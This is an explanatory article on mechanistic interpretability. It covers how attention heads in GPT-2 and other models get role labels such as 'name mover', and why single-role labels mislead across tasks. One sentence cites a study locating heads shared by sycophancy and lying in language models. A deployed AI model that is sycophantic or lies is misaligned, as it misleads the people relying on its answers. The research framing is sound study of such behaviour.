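# One Component, Several Roles: Functional Reuse in Language Models and the Limits of Single-Role Labels

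## Background: model components and how they get their names

Mechanistic interpretability explains what a neural network does by working out what its parts compute. In language models, much of this work involves finding the parts that matter for some behaviour and naming them, for example "induction head", "name mover head" or "deception feature". Most of these names describe what a part did on one kind of text. The part also runs on all the other text the model processes, where it may do something else, and anyone who relies on the name will then be wrong about the model.

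### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives a probability for every possible next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and refines that vector through a stack of layers. The main example below comes from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has 12 layers and is tiny by current standards.

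At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it, which is the only way layers pass information to each other. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their method on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can split it into what each component added, where a component is any part of the model they can study or alter separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

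Each layer has two blocks. The first holds the attention heads, the only components that move information from one token position to another. GPT-2 Small has 12 of them per layer, 144 in all, and researchers refer to them by number: 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. A head has two halves. The QK circuit (for query and key) sets where the head attends: it compares the vector at the current position with the vector at that position and each earlier one, and produces weights that add up to one. The OV circuit (for output and value) sets what the head writes once it attends there. Leaving out normalisation, with x_j for the vector at position j:

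attention weight A_ij = softmax over j of (x_i · W_QK · x_j / √d)

output at position i = sum over j of A_ij · (x_j · W_OV)

Here d is the size of the head's internal vectors. "Attend", "read" and "write" are only the field's shorthand for these multiplications. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's choice of positions is separable from what it moves. A name may therefore describe only one of the two.

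The second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. It is made up of neurons, each of which matches the residual stream against one pattern and adds a fixed vector in proportion to the match. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons, with each feature spread over several neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text) that researchers treat as standing for one concept.

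To separate features, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training penalizes it for poor reconstruction and for using too many features at once. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the model's vector has dimensions. A person or another language model then labels a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning that weaker activations of the same unit can suggest a different interpretation from the strongest ones.

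### The tools that produce names

The easiest evidence to collect about a head is its attention pattern, the table of weights A_ij on a given text. The pattern shows which tokens the head reads from, and many names come from it. But it covers only the QK half of the head, and a head can attend strongly to a token without influencing the answer.

Direct logit attribution measures what a component adds directly to the output. Because the logits are computed from a sum of component outputs, a researcher can multiply one head's output by the unembedding vector for a token to get the head's direct contribution to that token's score. The result excludes any influence the head has through later components.

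Researchers ablate a component by removing its output to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which can disrupt later layers if they depend on the component's usual average. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a chosen set of texts, so it removes only what varies across those texts.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but outputs "Paris" when they overwrite one mid-network vector with its counterpart from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The components that patching identifies depend on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that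 handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that handle the language.

Path patching narrows patching to a single route. The researcher changes one head's output, holds all other heads at their original values, and records how the input to one chosen receiver changes. In a final run, the researcher changes only that input. This makes it possible to distinguish head A's direct effect on the output from its effect through head B, which ordinary patching cannot do.

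Researchers can apply these methods in many ways. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that changing the metric or the method of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretation.

### Naming the heads of one circuit

The best-known set of head names comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study done mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as:

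"When John and Mary went to the store ..."

The right continuation is "John", the indirect object, rather than "Mary", the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

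For comparison, they used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a bottle of milk to". The sentences are still grammatical, but no name is the obvious answer. These sentences supplied the replacement activations for path patching and the averages for mean ablation. Averages over the original sentences would have kept some of the information the task needs, because each original sentence repeats a name.

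A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. Such a set of components and connections behind one behaviour is a circuit. In the order in which the model runs them, and applied to the sentence about John and Mary, the heads are:

| Name | Heads | Position where the head acts | Attends to | Effect |
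|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "Mary" | marks "went" as the word after "Mary" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, and less cleanly 0.10 | second "Mary" | first "Mary" | signals that the name repeats, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and less cleanly 5.8, 5.9 | second "Mary" | "went" | sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "Mary" | turns the name movers' attention away from "Mary" |
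| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "John" | raises the logit of "John" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "John" | lowers the logit of "John" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | copies names after ablation of the name movers |

The researchers discovered the heads in the opposite order, working back from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, so these heads had been supporting the right answer. The heads attended mostly to the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59, and the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit. To test the OV half separately, the researchers took the residual stream at a name early in the network, passed it through the head's OV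 matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The researchers therefore called these heads "name movers". The test is a good one for copying, but every token in it was a name, so it does not show whether the heads would move other words just as well.

In the same experiment, patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 had the opposite effect, raising the logit difference. These heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them "negative name movers". Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. Later work traced the effect to a more general operation called copy suppression.

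Next came the question of why the name movers attend to John rather than Mary. Path patching into their queries, the part of the QK computation that belongs to the current position, picked out four heads in layers 7 and 8. With all four patched, the name movers' attention shifted towards the first "Mary". The four heads had evidently been holding that attention down, and "S-inhibition" says so, with S for subject. They do it with two signals, one carrying the identity of the repeated name and one carrying its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in activations from sentences with swapped names or swapped positions, and found that a simple sum fits the results:

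logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

S_pos is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it is inverted. S_tok is 1 when the signal for the name itself is the original one, −1 when it is inverted, and 0 when the name is unrelated. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity, which is not apparent from the label.

Recent re-tests have weakened the S-inhibition label more than any other in the circuit. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a tool for re-running such experiments, confirmed that the name movers and negative name movers have the strongest effects in each direction. But patching through the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference for only two of the three name movers and slightly raised it for the third, head 9.6. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) looked at sentences that the model gets wrong and found that the object in the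 sentence, such as the bottle of milk, can change what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Patching only that altered signal into the name movers' queries made the circuit choose the wrong name on 120 of 137 error prompts. So the S-inhibition heads can push the model towards the wrong name as well as away from it, even on the task they were named for.

S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", but their output carries the position of the first, so an earlier component must have put that information at the second "Mary". Wang and colleagues patched into the values of the S-inhibition heads, the vectors these heads read and pass on, and found four earlier heads in two pairs. Two attend from the second "Mary" to the first, and were named duplicate token heads. The other two attend to "went", the word after the first "Mary".

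Heads with that second pattern were already known as induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe them as heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise the probability that the same token comes next. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning, because the heads treat B having followed A before as evidence that B will follow A again. The mechanism needs an earlier head that marks each token with the one before it, and Wang and colleagues found two such previous token heads feeding heads 5.5 and 6.9. They also confirmed on repeated sequences of random tokens that 5.5 and 6.9 show the standard induction behaviour, though the field has since used more than one definition of it. In the IOI sentence, however, the standard behaviour would be to predict "went" after the second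 "Mary", which does not help the model name John. The circuit instead uses the position information in the heads' output. The label therefore describes where the heads attend correctly but is misleading about what they contribute here. Wang and colleagues say they did not work out how the position signal arises.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers, expecting the behaviour to break, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. *MURANO* reports the same oddity in its re-test, where mean ablation of the three heads raised the score slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues kept the eight strongest that had no other label, using a cut-off that they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight look like name movers in an intact model. Of the other four, two copy both names equally, one prefers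 the first "Mary", and one attends to the second. The label "backup name mover" therefore describes what these heads do when the name movers are ablated, but is a poor guide to what any of them does in an intact model.

The circuit accounts for the task fairly well. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it, they still recovered 87% of the logit difference. However, a targeted search found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit is missing something. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task without them.

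### From fifteen templates to all other text

The names are now better known than the experiment behind them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the name movers and S-inhibition heads as textbook knowledge. The answer credits the work to the wrong organisation and says that S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit, when the original finding was that they redirect the attention of other heads.

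Researchers also reuse labels across models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the IOI circuit again in the larger GPT-2 Medium, including a negative mover head, 19.1. That head attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers the subject's score, so it helps the correct answer, more than any other head does, whereas the heads with the same label in GPT-2 Small lower the correct answer's score.

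Wang and colleagues also briefly tested the heads outside their templates. On repeated random tokens, most of the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads behaved as their names predict, but head 0.10, one of the less clean duplicate token heads, did not. On ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token, and it attends to an earlier copy when the token is a repeated name. Most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, also affected the prediction of random tokens, where there were no names or indirect objects. They concluded from their induction heads that the "mainline functionality of a component does not always give a full picture".

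The patching experiments don't show what these heads do on other text because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, patching results cover only the prompts used. Those prompts, sentences about two people and a bottle of milk, are a tiny share of a model's data. Tools for looking further are recent. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an interactive viewer for investigating attention heads, similar in spirit to earlier tools that show how a neuron or feature activates across the full range of a model's data.

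## What a role claim says and what evidence supports it

When Wang and colleagues called head 9.6 of GPT-2 Small a name mover, they claimed that the head copies the token it attends to, that the circuit outputs the indirect object through this copying, and that the head's output raises the score of the correct name. On a new text, one of these claims can hold while the others fail, so each needs its own evidence.

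### Operation, task role and signed effect

A component's operation is what it computes from its inputs, described without naming a task. The head's operation is copying. A task role is what that operation contributes to a particular task, here supplying the name. A signed effect is whether the component raises or lowers the model's preference for the correct answer, and by how much.

Head 15.14 of GPT-2 Medium shows why a head's operation, its task role and the size of its contribution need separate terms. Merullo and colleagues studied it on IOI and on a task called Colored Objects, where a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. The head attends to the indirect object on IOI and to the colour words on Colored Objects. In both tasks, the more it attends to a word, the more it raises that word's score, so its operation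 stays the same while its task role changes from name mover to colour mover. It is the most important mover on Colored Objects, where it supplies 28% of the logit difference, but on IOI head 18.5 contributes much more.

The sign of the effect depends on what the head attends to. Suppose a prompt offers one right option and one wrong one, and a head does nothing except raise or lower the scores of the tokens it attends to. Its direct contribution to the logit difference is then roughly:

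effect ≈ k · (a_right − a_wrong)

Here a_right and a_wrong are the head's attention weights on the two options. k depends on the OV circuit, and is positive for a head that copies and negative for a head that suppresses. The bracketed term depends on the QK circuit and on the information that earlier components supply. A copying head therefore harms the answer whenever it attends more to the wrong option. For example, on Colored Objects, head 19.15 of GPT-2 Medium attends too strongly to "brown" when that colour is in the list, which causes a large share of the model's errors. The negative movers hurt the answer on IOI in GPT-2 Small but help in GPT-2 Medium because the bracketed term changes sign between the two models while k stays negative.

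Some components, such as the S-inhibition heads, act mainly through later components, so their direct effect on the answer is a poor guide to their role. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, therefore measured two things. Importance is how far the right answer's lead shrinks when they replace a component's activation with its average. Influence is how much a later component changes when they nudge an earlier one by a fixed amount. They gave models the same facts about a small graph, changed only the question, and measured how far each pattern shifted as the angle between the lists of values for the two questions. In the four models where they compared the two measures, the pattern of influence shifted more than the pattern of importance, by amounts ranging from less than one degree in a Falcon model to 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B. However,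 a single point in the residual stream made up nearly all of the importance pattern, which left that pattern little room to shift.

A task role is easy to mistake for an operation. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads that help a model work out which sense of an ambiguous word is meant, in one model with 14 million parameters and another with 410 million. Changing the position or part of speech of words disturbed the heads in the smaller model considerably more than those in the larger one. The paper speculates that these heads may perform some lower-level operation that happens to help with ambiguous words. If so, "disambiguation head" would correctly describe their task role but not their operation, and nobody could tell this from the original sentences alone.

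### Four cases that one label can hide

In the mildest case, a component performs the same operation in several tasks. The label "name mover" is too narrow for head 15.14, but a broader one such as "copies the token it attends to" covers its role across tasks. The tasks also share much of the surrounding circuit.

If a component performs several unrelated operations, no broader phrase will help, and the description should be a list that indicates how often each operation applies. Such lists may often be necessary for heads. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, over 102,400 positions in ordinary documents. The census sorted each head's attention into operations by the tokens that received it, leaving out attention sinks, which are tokens that absorb a head's unneeded attention. For the median head, the most common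 operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. This is evidence about where heads read, but a head that reads from many kinds of token might still do the same thing with all of them.

Counting the tasks an attention head takes part in does not show whether the head reuses one operation or performs several. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) labelled heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with eight functions, such as recalling knowledge and making decisions, and found that 18% of the labelled heads took part in more than one. The paper selected heads by how accurately a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could read each function from them, so the overlap may come from one operation used for several functions, several operations in the same head, or information that only passes through the head.

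A component's effect can also change sign between tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found a head that opposes the correct answer on two rule tasks and supports it on antonyms. By the formula above, a change in what the head attends to is enough to change the sign, even if its operation stays the same.

In the remaining case, an operation runs without affecting the answer. Head 19.1, the negative mover that matters so much to GPT-2 Medium on IOI, contributes only about 1% of the logit difference on Colored Objects. It puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and typically less than 5% on the colour words, though its small effect still looks like suppression. The inhibition heads are more active. Head 12.3 attends to the colour words and writes against them, but it does so for right and wrong colours alike, so its signal doesn't help the movers pick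 the right one. When Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition heads' signal to the movers, the logit difference rose by 1–3%. A researcher who knew only Colored Objects would have had little reason to name any of these heads, and an ablation there would suggest that they do almost nothing.

Attention patterns alone cannot distinguish these cases. *Attention Head Labels*, a short set of notes, recommends treating head labels as hypotheses about computations. It would count a label as a claim about mechanism only after someone has checked what the head writes and whether changing the head changes the behaviour the label names.

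### Function as a contribution to a capacity

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with organs. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, yet biologists call only the pumping its function. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) explained the difference by looking at how scientists account for what a whole system can do. They break a capacity of the system down into simpler capacities of its parts, organized in a certain way. A part's function is whichever of its capacities in that system an adequate explanation relies on, so the function is relative to both the explanation and the system capacity being explained.

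For head 15.14, φ is copying the token it attends to, ψ is naming the indirect object, and A is the IOI circuit. If ψ is instead naming the colour of a pencil, A must change too, so the head's function is relative to a different explanation. In Cummins's example of an assembly line that makes several products, a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one product but be that worker's function for another. Even the sound of the heart could count as a function in an explanation of some psychological effect of hearing it. On this account, asking for a head's function makes sense only if we say which capacity of the model we want to explain. *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds* reports that there is now wide consensus on this general approach to functions.

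Cummins also distinguishes having a capacity from using it. Something may be able to pump without ever functioning as a pump. The distinction fits head 19.1 on Colored Objects, where the head can suppress tokens but has almost no effect on the answer.

Cummins argues against defining a part's function as something the system needs it to do. A person's left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, although the person could do without it as long as the right one works. Similarly, backup heads in GPT-2 Small can stand in for the name movers, so a small loss after ablation does not refute a role claim.

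Cummins adds that a functional explanation is more interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different from it in kind. This is a good reason for labels to name operations rather than task roles. Copying a token, for example, is much simpler than finding an indirect object, the task it helps explain. Calling a part a "disambiguation head" instead gives it the ability that needed explaining.

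### One label for every task

Cummins's account allows a part as many functions as there are capacities it helps explain. In 2005, the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued instead that each brain region should get one label, abstract enough to cover every task that engages it. The philosopher Colin Klein describes their main example, a patch of the left fusiform gyrus, in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*. Researchers had taken its function to be identifying the visual form of words, because it is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards. But it is also active when people name pictures, name patches of colour or read braille, so Price and Friston proposed the label "sensorimotor integration". They hoped labels like this would let people infer a region's function from its activity and predict which region would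 be active from the function.

Klein objects that the new label is true but too vague to be useful. Nearly all of the cortex integrates perception and movement at some level of description, so the label does not explain why reading engages this region rather than another. It is also hard to think of a theory of reading that the label would rule out. He compares the region to the pistons of a diesel truck, which normally drive the truck but slow it by compressing air when the engine brake is on. Saying that the pistons change or maintain the truck's speed covers both roles, but it is also true of everything else under the hood.

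The truck example is weaker than it looks, because Klein generalized over the pistons' roles in the truck when he could have named the operation they perform in the cylinder. "Compressing gas" covers both cases and is specific. Naming the operation works well for another case he discusses. A computer's Fourier transform routine finds removable detail in an image program and separates channels in an audio program, but in every program it converts a signal into its frequencies or back again. Whether a part can have one useful label for all tasks depends on whether it performs one nameable operation in all of them.

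Saying that an attention head "moves information between positions" is uninformative, since every head does that. "Copies the token it attends to" is a better label because it could be false, and for some mover heads it is. Merullo and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Medium on prompts such as "The capital of France is". Several heads that act as movers in the other two tasks, including 19.15, attend to "France" and raise the score of "Paris". A head that only copied tokens would raise the score of "France". MLPs in earlier layers have already built up the vector at "France", and the heads take the name of the capital from it. We could widen the label to "raises the score of something encoded at the position it attends to", but then we could no longer use it to predict which token's score will rise.

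Klein prefers to keep the specific labels and attach a context to each. If region R does F in context C, one may conclude that R does F in any new case within C, but nothing about cases outside it. "Name mover on IOI sentences" is one such label. This approach avoids overclaiming, but researchers still have to decide which new texts count as the same context, and Klein warns that they may be badly wrong about which tasks belong together. With a language model, they can at least test that decision by experiment.

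### Four kinds of evidence

Most role claims start with evidence about either what activates a component or what its activation causes, but not both. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the two, recommends describing both, and treats each description as provisional until someone has validated it. Labels for sparse autoencoder features often describe only what activates the feature. *Case Study*, an online assessment of such features, notes that a feature's direction is known exactly, but its role in the model's computation is almost entirely uncharacterized.

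Causal claims require evidence from interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test necessity by ablating the component, and sufficiency by patching its activation into a run that lacks the relevant information.

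In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) distinguished four kinds of evidence that researchers usually combine, and asked whether they support the conclusions researchers draw. Necessity means that removing a head impairs performance on the task. Decodability means that a simple classifier can read task information from the head's activation. Same-prompt repair means that restoring the head's original activation after an ablation undoes the damage. Cross-prompt transfer means that moving the activation into a different prompt makes the model perform the computation from the original prompt. Only cross-prompt transfer tests whether a head carries a computation that still works in a new context.

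He tested heads in three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on five families of short questions. These covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as odd or even, the order of dates, and adding or subtracting clock times. Each family had 25 questions, and factual recall served as a control family. To find candidate heads, Quirke set each head's output to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. He then scored the head by its selectivity:

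selectivity = damage to the target family − largest damage to any other family

He collected the best five heads for each model and family. In 13 of the 18 combinations, counting factual recall, the damage from ablating them was cleanly selective. In one strong case, ablating Qwen's five heads for clock times lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875, which cut its probability to about 15% of what it had been. The largest fall in log-probability in any other family was 0.486.

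A classifier could also identify a prompt's task family from the five heads' combined activations, with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93. But when Quirke ran the same analysis on randomly chosen heads from the same layers, the accuracy was as high or higher. Decodability therefore gave little reason to single out these five heads.

Same-prompt repair involves ablating a head at every position, then restoring its activation in either the question or the answer to find out when the head matters. Qwen's leading head for clock times, L0H0 (layer 0, head 0), matters while the model processes the question, since restoring it there repaired 0.82 of the damage, compared with 0.06 in the answer. For the leading arithmetic head, L23H12, restoration repaired 0.02 of the damage in the question and all of it in the answer. In a larger test, ablating L23H12 spoiled 11 of 120 arithmetic answers but did slightly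 more damage in another family, which counts against labeling it simply an arithmetic head.

L0H0 looked like a good candidate for a head that makes the model add. To test this, Quirke took the head's activation from a question about adding hours and patched it into a matched question about subtracting them. The log-probability of the answer to the addition question rose by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as likely. Without a control, this result would look like a successful transfer of addition.

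The control was a source question that required the same computation as the target but differed in surface details such as wording. If L0H0 carried only the choice between adding and subtracting, this patch should have had little effect, because the choice was already the same. Instead, the log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.338, and those of implausible and wrongly formatted answers rose too. Quirke concludes that the patch carried over broad context from the source prompt. He also used sources with the same answer but a different computation, random patches of matching size, and patches from the target prompt itself, which should change nothing. To count as a transfer, a patch had to do better than the controls and change the top-ranked answer.

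No head that he tested met this standard, even where repair within the question was almost complete:

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired in the question | Change in log-probability of the source answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | control rose more |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | control moved about as much |
| Llama, odd/even and similar | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | no effect |
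| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | no effect |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 | slight move the wrong way |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 | wrong direction |

The experiment that came closest to success strengthened a few directions within Qwen's head L14H15 that carry information about picking the largest, smallest or closest item. This raised the source answer's log-probability by 0.222, and strengthening the signal further had a larger effect. But it changed none of the answers on ten questions where the model was nearly undecided, and the control with the same answer produced a similar shift.

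It is less clear what the failures show about the models. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family have the full set of transfer controls, and the transfer results lack a complete set of confidence intervals. Quirke also checked whether his method could detect a transferable state where one was known to exist, with mixed results. In Qwen, he averaged activations over worked examples of a task to get a function vector, a direction that makes the model perform that task. Adding it to prompts that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. He then trained three copies of a tiny model on addition and subtraction. One copy formed a compact signal for the choice of operation, which he could use to override the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best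 random control. The other two copies did not form a strong signal, so they could not serve as a check.

The main experiment tested whether a head's activation could override an explicit instruction in a full-sized model, and none of the successful checks tested this. The failures may therefore partly reflect a method that cannot detect the effect. The state might also be spread over several heads or be in the MLPs, which the transfer tests did not cover. An extension to two-step sums in Qwen, using a direction in the residual stream, also failed, and the model never gave the source answer in 32 trials in each direction. Quirke does not claim that models lack a portable signal for the choice of computation. The results support the narrower conclusion that the first three kinds of evidence can be present without the fourth, so they cannot substitute for it.

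A failed transfer also does not count against every role claim. If head 15.14 copies the name "Alice" in one prompt, patching its output into another should make "Alice" more likely there, whatever the second prompt asks for. The patch would transfer the name but no instruction, so it would fail as a transfer of computation while confirming that the head copies. To test whether the head copies across tasks, one has to change what it attends to and check whether it still copies.

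Quirke's search was also a poor way to find heads like this one, because its selectivity score subtracts the damage that removing a head does in other families. A head that mattered equally for arithmetic, dates and clock times would score about zero for each, and could easily be left off every list. Mistral's L0H29 had nearly this profile, though it did make a list. Ablating it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.877 in arithmetic and by almost as much in another family, so its selectivity was only 0.001. Within each model, no head made the top five for more than one family. Quirke takes this as evidence against a simple account in which all the computations share the same heads, but the search could have missed shared heads.

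## One operation shared by several tasks

In 2023, Merullo and colleagues tested whether a language model uses a separate set of components for each task. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task with quite different wording and grammar, and found that GPT-2 Medium solves both with largely the same attention heads. If every task had its own components, researchers would need a separate circuit for each one, and all the circuits together would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

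### Two circuits in GPT-2 Medium

A Colored Objects prompt asks for the colour of one of three listed objects, after a solved example that shows the format. Merullo and colleagues generated 1,000 such prompts from 17 kinds of object and eight colours. GPT-2 Small does badly on these prompts, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads (24 layers of 16). GPT-2 Medium gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every IOI sentence, but it answers only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its wrong answers are always one of the other colours in the question.

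For each task, they used path patching to trace the circuit backwards from the logits to the movers, then to the heads that steer the movers' attention, and finally to the heads that feed into those.

Both tasks use mostly the same heads early and late in the network. The early ones are duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect a repeated word (a name in IOI, the object in Colored Objects). The late ones are mover heads, such as 15.14 and 16.15, which copy a word from the prompt.

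The two circuits differ in their middle steps. In IOI, three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) direct the movers' attention away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend from the end of the prompt to the question, mainly to the object and the word "color", and pass on which object the question is about. The repetition therefore directs the movers' attention toward a token in this task, rather than away from one.

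The researchers tested the content gatherers by blocking these heads' attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours, whereas blocking randomly chosen heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%. Blocking attention to the object alone reduced accuracy by a similar amount, but blocking attention to "color" alone did not reduce it. The prompt contains other clues that the answer is a colour, so this doesn't prove that the heads ignore the word.

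"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" reports that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%, when the most important 2% of heads are kept at each step. Of the other seven, only Colored Objects uses the three content gatherers, and only IOI uses the three inhibition heads and negative mover 19.1.

### Redirecting four heads

The four IOI-only heads run on Colored Objects without helping, because they don't single out the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads perform the same operation on any material, they should become useful once they attend to the right words. They forced the heads to attend from the end of the prompt to the two wrong colours, with half the attention on each:

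| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes.

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend. A negative mover head suppresses the tokens it attends to, so making it attend to the two wrong colours was bound to favour the right one.

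The inhibition heads' effect on the movers is better evidence, because it fits the pattern expected from the IOI circuit. On the questions the model already got right, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across all heads, those that had supported the answer most before the intervention tended to gain the most, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

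The link between the inhibition heads and the movers can therefore work on colours as well as names, but the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses it for colours. Without the intervention, the inhibition heads slightly harm the answer on Colored Objects. The paper's guess is that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use, because the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

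### How much overlap to expect

An overlap of 78% needs a baseline. The appendix defines overlap only as the proportion of shared nodes, but the numbers add up if 32 is the union of the two sets: 25 shared heads, four used only by IOI and three used only by Colored Objects. The IOI set then has 29 heads and the Colored Objects set 28. Two random sets of these sizes would share

29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1 heads

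which is about 4% of their union. A strict reading of the 2% cut-off would give slightly smaller sets and an even lower baseline.

This calculation treats every head as equally likely to matter, so it understates the overlap expected by chance. Movers are in late layers, and many heads attend mostly to a sink. Other studies account for this. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for heads common to sycophancy and lying, also uses a random baseline that accounts for the heads' layers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) excludes sink heads when it compares the top 16 heads for different examples of a copying task, which gives baselines of 3% to 7% of the union. But even if only a third of GPT-2 Medium's heads were real candidates, chance would account for about six of the 25 shared heads.

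Merullo and colleagues give two comparisons that help show whether any two tasks would share this many heads. In the greater-than task, the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They found 18 components for this task and report that three (17%) are also in the IOI circuit and four (22%) are in the Colored Objects circuit. For naming the capital of a country, they found 16 components, four (25%) of which overlap with both circuits.

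These percentages aren't comparable with the 78%. They divide by the size of one circuit instead of the union, and they count MLPs, which the 78% leaves out. The table below counts only heads and divides by the union in every case:

| Pair of tasks | Heads in each circuit | Shared heads | Share of union | Shared heads expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Colored Objects | 29, 28 | 25 | 78% | 2.1 |
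| IOI, greater-than | 29, 9 | 3 | 9% | 0.7 |
| Colored Objects, greater-than | 28, 9 | 4 | 12% | 0.7 |
| IOI, capitals | 29, 7 | 4 | 13% | 0.5 |

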